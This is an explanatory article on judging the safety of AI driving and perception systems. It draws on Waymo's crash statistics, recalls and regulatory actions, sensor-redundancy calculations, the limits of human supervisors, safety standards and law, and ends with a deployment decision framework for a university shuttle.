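Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance alone can't explain the gap. If the human figure is right, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

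Waymo argues that its cars must be able to handle many of the difficult situations that people handle, because otherwise its crash rates would be higher. Keeping the cars off the road would also do harm. If human drivers had driven the same miles and crashed at the average rate, about 55 more crashes would have killed or seriously injured someone. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that deploying such cars when they are only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones.

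Outside evidence mostly supports Waymo's safety record. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI back the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. In an insurance study covering 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so the advantage doesn't come only from comparing new cars with old ones. Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the company's crash rate per mile is falling.

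The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has too few freeway miles. It includes little or no driving in snow, doesn't adjust for time of day, and combines results from many versions of the software. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare deaths separately, and that the comparison isn't meant to establish whether its cars are "safe enough". Waymo makes that judgement before each release, using a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by test results.

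A crash in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows how much a safety judgment can depend on the human driver chosen for comparison. A child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes Waymo's account that the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. Waymo's model predicts that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph, with more than five times the impact energy. But that comparison assumes the same situation, including the approach speed, and a careful driver might have been going more slowly. NHTSA is investigating how the car should behave near a school at drop-off time.

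### Failures to perceive and failures to plan

Waymo's recalls involve tasks that any licensed driver should manage, but they don't all point to weak perception:

| Situation | What the car perceived | What it then did |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped school bus | The bus, for which it stopped or was stopping | Moved off while the bus's stop signals were still on |
| Flooded road | Water that might be too deep to cross | Slowed down but kept going |
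| Freeway construction zone | Sometimes not the zone | Drove in at speed |
| Police officer directing traffic | The signal to stop, until other vehicles hid the officer | Moved off without permission |

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, traces the school-bus failures to planning. Waymo had designed its software not to block buses and other priority vehicles. After a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way and make it drive on. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. By 17 November, it had updated all 3,067 affected cars.

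The flood recall of May 2026 covered 3,791 cars. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car on a 40 mph road detected water that might be impassable and continued at reduced speed. This also looks like a planning failure, but judging water depth is partly a perception task, and the report doesn't give the car's depth estimate.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives both kinds of cause for the June 2026 freeway recall of 3,871 cars. In April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them, which is a perception failure. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into closed lanes. The report attributes this to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone, so outsiders can't tell how many cars failed in each way.

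Waymo recalled its cars in November over the police-signal failure, which does not fit neatly into either category. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, describes a car that read an officer's stop signal correctly and waited. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from view. When the junction looked clear, the car set off and collided with another vehicle. A test that scored single images would not have revealed the problem, because the car perceived the instruction but failed to retain it.

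A better detector would therefore have prevented only some of these failures, and the recalls are stronger evidence of poor driving than of poor perception.

### Repairs followed by more failures

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into Waymo's school-bus repair because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the update. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the query covers 2,895 cars. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is withheld from the filing as confidential, and that a query is not a finding that the repair failed.

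The word "most" could mislead here because the period after the repair was much longer than the period before it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, while nearly a year passed between the repair and the query. If there was one incident a week before the repair and one every five weeks afterwards, there would have been 9 incidents before it and 10 in the 50 weeks after it. Most would then have come after the repair, even though it had cut the incident rate by 80%.

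Waymo's reply makes this explanation harder to accept. If the incidents stopped when the citations did, the later ones fell within about 15 weeks and would have had to happen at more than 60% of the earlier weekly rate to outnumber the earlier ones. Neither calculation is conclusive, because the number of cars changed and NHTSA may have counted incidents from before the faulty release. At least one later incident also involved human error as well as the original fault.

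The evidence on freeways is clearer. Waymo began updating its cars on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the ban will last until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action.

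Waymo then suspended freeway trips in other states too, and on 19 November it filed a new recall covering 4,488 cars. It still had no software fix for the closed-lane problem. Waymo stresses that none of these freeway incidents caused a collision or injury. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a spokesperson calls the November recalls standard steps in validating and refining the technology.

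### Whether a basic failure undermines the record

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former safety adviser to NHTSA, argues in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023) that AI failures are hard to predict and that estimating probabilities is not the same as judging under uncertainty. This matters when extrapolating from test results to new conditions. A driving examiner can watch someone for half an hour and license them for roads they have never seen, because a person with one driving ability usually has the others. Someone who handles busy junctions well will almost certainly recognise a closed road. With software, one ability is much weaker evidence of another. PlanT 2.0, for example, handled Fail2Drive's construction site perfectly when the cones were present but not when they were removed.

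Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, gives another reason not to rely on averages. He and William Widen argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that a vehicle without a driver must also enforce its own operating limits and respect legal and ethical constraints. A lower injury total doesn't show that the vehicle meets these requirements. If a car reduced injuries overall but increased the danger to children at bus stops, the average wouldn't show that risk had shifted to people who never agreed to it.

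Waymo's defenders can answer that human drivers also often fail at basic tasks. Waymo says its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. At 2,000 a week, the 12 citations over seven weeks would be about 1 per 1,200 encounters, though police and bus cameras don't catch every violation. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana called an early school-bus incident an "edge case". The average record also already includes the consequences of any odd mistakes the cars made on surface streets.

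That last argument works only for mistakes that happen often enough to produce crashes. A car that passes a stopped school bus usually doesn't encounter a child, though the Austin school district described one case in which a student was still in the road. Even if Waymo's cars had passed 30 stopped buses without a collision, that would support only the claim that fewer than about one in ten such passes ends in a collision. A record of 271 million miles adds little, because almost none of those miles involved passing a stopped school bus. The record also doesn't help much with faults introduced by a new release, as the school-bus fault was.

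How well a safety record carries over to new conditions depends on how similar they are to the old ones. In Atlanta, which has its own road layout and traffic patterns, Waymo reports 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over its first 5.4 million miles. On freeways, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into construction zones, a problem that could not be seen in their excellent surface-street record. A regulator therefore had good reason to remove the cars from freeways and leave them on city streets. The freeway failures don't show that the cars are dangerous in general, and nobody has shown that their freeway crash rate is worse than that of human drivers.

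The university can't use the argument from averages, because its shuttle has no record. At 100 miles a day, the shuttle would need about 7,400 years to cover the distance that Waymo's cars have driven, so the university has to base its decision on tests and safeguards.

### Restricting where the system operates

Narrowing the operating domain can make a weak model acceptable, but only if the operator can enforce the boundary. After the flooded-road incident, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to avoid higher-speed roads when and where flash flooding is more likely, a restriction reported in Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident*. Such a rule relies on forecasts and maps instead of the car's perception of the water in front of it.

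Closed freeway lanes are harder to exclude. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo narrowed its operating domain on 6 November to keep its cars away from them, but three more cars drove in three days later. A company can use a schedule to exclude planned roadworks, but schedules can be wrong and crews sometimes close lanes at short notice. A car then has to recognise the closure itself, which is the task it was failing. Excluding all freeways is crude, but a car can follow that rule using only its position.

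The shuttle team can apply the same test to its own restrictions. It can enforce "daylight only" with a timetable, and "no heavy rain" with a rain gauge or a decision by a person at the depot. It can't enforce "no pedestrians in dark clothing", because the shuttle would have to detect those pedestrians to apply the restriction.

### When a second sensor counts as a safeguard

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of the people in the shuttle's path, which would give a joint miss rate of 0.01% if their failures were independent. But suppose also that a tenth of the camera's misses have a cause, such as dense fog, that blinds the lidar too. Let *p₁* be the camera's miss rate, *c* the share of its misses with such a common cause, and *p₂* the lidar's miss rate in all other cases. Then:

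*joint miss rate = p₁ × [c + (1 − c) × p₂]* = 0.01 × [0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01] = 0.00109

The joint failure rate is about 0.11%, nearly eleven times the rate for independent failures. Buying a better lidar hardly helps, because cutting its failure rate *p₂* from 1% to 0.1% only lowers the joint rate from 0.109% to 0.101%. Halving the share of failures with a common cause, from 10% to 5%, lowers it to 0.06%. The team should therefore focus on finding what the two sensors' failures have in common.

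Besides fog, a dirty window or a failed power supply could affect both sensors if they share it. If one trained network combines their signals, an error in that network can also waste information from the lidar, which may be why TransFuser++ failed at Fail2Drive's printed walls. A more independent safeguard would be a simple program that reads the lidar directly and brakes for any solid object in the path, without trying to identify it. This program would need its own connection to the brakes, because if its output went through the planner, a planning error could override it, much as Waymo's planner drove on after the car had detected the flood.

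Some causes of failure affect every sensor. A parked van can hide a child from the camera, the lidar and the driver. In its school-bus recall report, Waymo notes as a safeguard that the cars' systems for detecting and avoiding people still worked while they passed the buses. That safeguard is reasonable for a child in plain view but weaker for one who steps out from in front of the bus, and that danger is a large part of the reason traffic is required to stop. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car detected a child as soon as she began to emerge from behind an SUV, but still hit her.

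A team can find out what a safeguard adds only by testing it on the cases the detector misses. A lidar program that finds 99% of all pedestrians may find only half of those that a camera-based detector misses. To claim with 95% confidence that the lidar program catches at least 90% of the camera's misses, the team needs to test it on 29 independent misses and see it catch every one.

### What a human supervisor can catch

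A person is often the last safeguard, and an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows how that can fail. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reports that an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up students. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

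The car's initial decision to stop was right, and the human check made the outcome worse. To guard against this, the shuttle's rules could let a remote worker tell it to stop or stay stopped, but not to move off while its sensors still indicate a hazard. More shuttles would then be stranded, and someone would have to go out and move them. Waymo says an independent audit found its remote assistance program in line with industry best practice. But an audit of procedures doesn't measure how often workers give wrong answers, so an operator should measure that separately by sending them recorded scenes with known answers.

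A safety driver on board has a better view but has nothing to do for long periods. In 2018, the safety driver of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, was looking at a phone when the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her.

Better detectors can make supervision harder. If the shuttle meets 20 people in its path each day and misses 1 in 1,000, the driver will see one miss every 50 days on average. Few people stay ready to brake for an event that rare, especially without a warning. The Tesla investigation concerns the same problem. The university assumed that the driver would catch nine misses in ten. If tests on ordinary shifts show that drivers catch only half, the miss rate allowed for the rest of the system drops to a fifth of the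 original.

A driver and a detector can also fail for the same reason, since darkness and rain impair both. The nine-in-ten figure may be accurate by day but far too high on a wet night, when the detector is least reliable.

### What standards and law require

Industry standards describe how to argue that a system is safe, but leave developers to set most of the numbers. ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazards, search for unknown ones, and show that the remaining risk meets their own acceptance criteria. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies similar reasoning to AI components in road vehicles. It covers training and test data, the model's safety requirements, and monitoring after release. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before a topic is ready for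 a full standard.

Koopman led the drafting of the original version of UL 4600, a safety standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. The developer must write a safety case, have it independently assessed, and, after release, track indicators that could show that an assumption in the safety case was wrong. For example, if a safety case assumes that cars never pass stopped school buses, every violation counts against it, even if nobody is hurt. UL 4600 doesn't prescribe a number of test miles or a maximum miss rate, so a university will learn little by asking only whether a supplier complies. It should ask for the safety case and check the evidence behind the claims that matter on its route.

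The EU's AI Act turns some of this into law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life, and their instructions for use to state how accurate they are. It lists backup plans and technical redundancy as ways to achieve robustness. The Act also requires human oversight and warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under the amendments known as the digital omnibus, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) to AI that is a safety component of regulated products. Vehicles that need type approval, including cars, are largely exempt from these articles, but the EU must take the requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

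In the United States, car makers don't need federal approval before selling a vehicle. They certify that it meets existing standards, and NHTSA can investigate and order a recall if a defect appears. States control permits for driverless operation. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that makers of light driverless vehicles must complete 50,000 miles in each test phase, first with a safety driver and then without. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers are in 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.19 per 50,000 miles. An average human driver would therefore have an 83% chance of covering that distance without an injury crash, so completing the mileage is very weak evidence about injury risk, though it can still reveal frequent basic failures.

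Regulators usually review medical devices before sale. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, issued in January 2025, recommends testing on data that is independent of the training data and represents the intended patients, with separate results for relevant subgroups. Such results would have exposed the collapsed-lung detector's weakness on patients without a chest drain. Other FDA guidance lets a maker submit a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them, and then make those changes without a new application each time. The guidance is not legally binding, but a hospital could ask for the same information before buying, and a shuttle operator could require a similar plan for each software update.

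### A decision for the shuttle

None of these rules would decide the shuttle's case, so the university needs its own. It has accepted at most one failure to brake for every 10,000 people in the shuttle's path, which gives:

*detector's miss rate × share the safeguard misses × share the driver misses ≤ 0.0001*

The last two shares must come from cases that the earlier layers missed. If drivers catch nine in ten of those, the original detector needs a safeguard at least this good:

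| Condition | Detector's miss rate | Share of its misses that the safeguard must catch |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 1.0% | 90% |
| Dry night | 8.75% | 98.9% |
| Rainy night | 20% | 99.5% |

A lidar emergency stop might reach 90% in daylight, but it is much less likely to reach 99.5% in heavy rain, where spray can affect both sensors and the driver also sees less. The university can use its test results to decide whether to deploy, restrict, repair or refuse. If more than one row below applies, the university should choose the most restrictive decision.

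| Test result | Decision | Applied to the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| The detector meets its limit in every condition, on independent data, with enough cases, and the whole shuttle passes closed-loop tests | Deploy, and keep logging misses and needless stops | A future detector might qualify. This one misses ten times too many people even by day. |
| The system meets its limit only in some conditions, and the operator can enforce the boundary | Restrict to those conditions | Run on a daylight timetable and keep the shuttle in the depot in rain, snow and fog |
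| The detector fails its limit, but an independent safeguard, tested on its misses, brings the whole system within the limit | Restrict to conditions where this holds | Run by day with the lidar stop and a safety driver, if both perform as required |
| There are no failures, but too few cases to support the claim | Restrict to closed-road trials until there are enough | Treat a few clean runs in snow as a reason to test further, not to carry passengers |
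| Training and test data overlap, or the score survives when testers remove the object | Repair the test before judging the model | Split the recordings by drive and score the detector again |
| The system fails a basic task, and the team knows the cause | Repair, then repeat all tests and add fresh cases of the failure | Retrain for people with umbrellas, then test on new people on other evenings |
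| The system fails a basic task, and the cause is unknown or also disables the safeguard | Refuse in the affected conditions | Don't run on unlit roads in heavy rain |
| The same failure returns after a repair | Refuse in those conditions until someone other than the supplier confirms a new repair | Withdraw the shuttle from the affected part of the route |

The original detector does not qualify for use at night but may qualify for restricted service by day. The 95 pedestrians it missed in daylight can serve as a first test of the lidar stop if they are all different people and the vehicle recorded lidar data at the same time. To support a catch rate of at least 90%, the lidar program can miss at most four of them. If it misses more, the shuttle stays in the depot by day as well.
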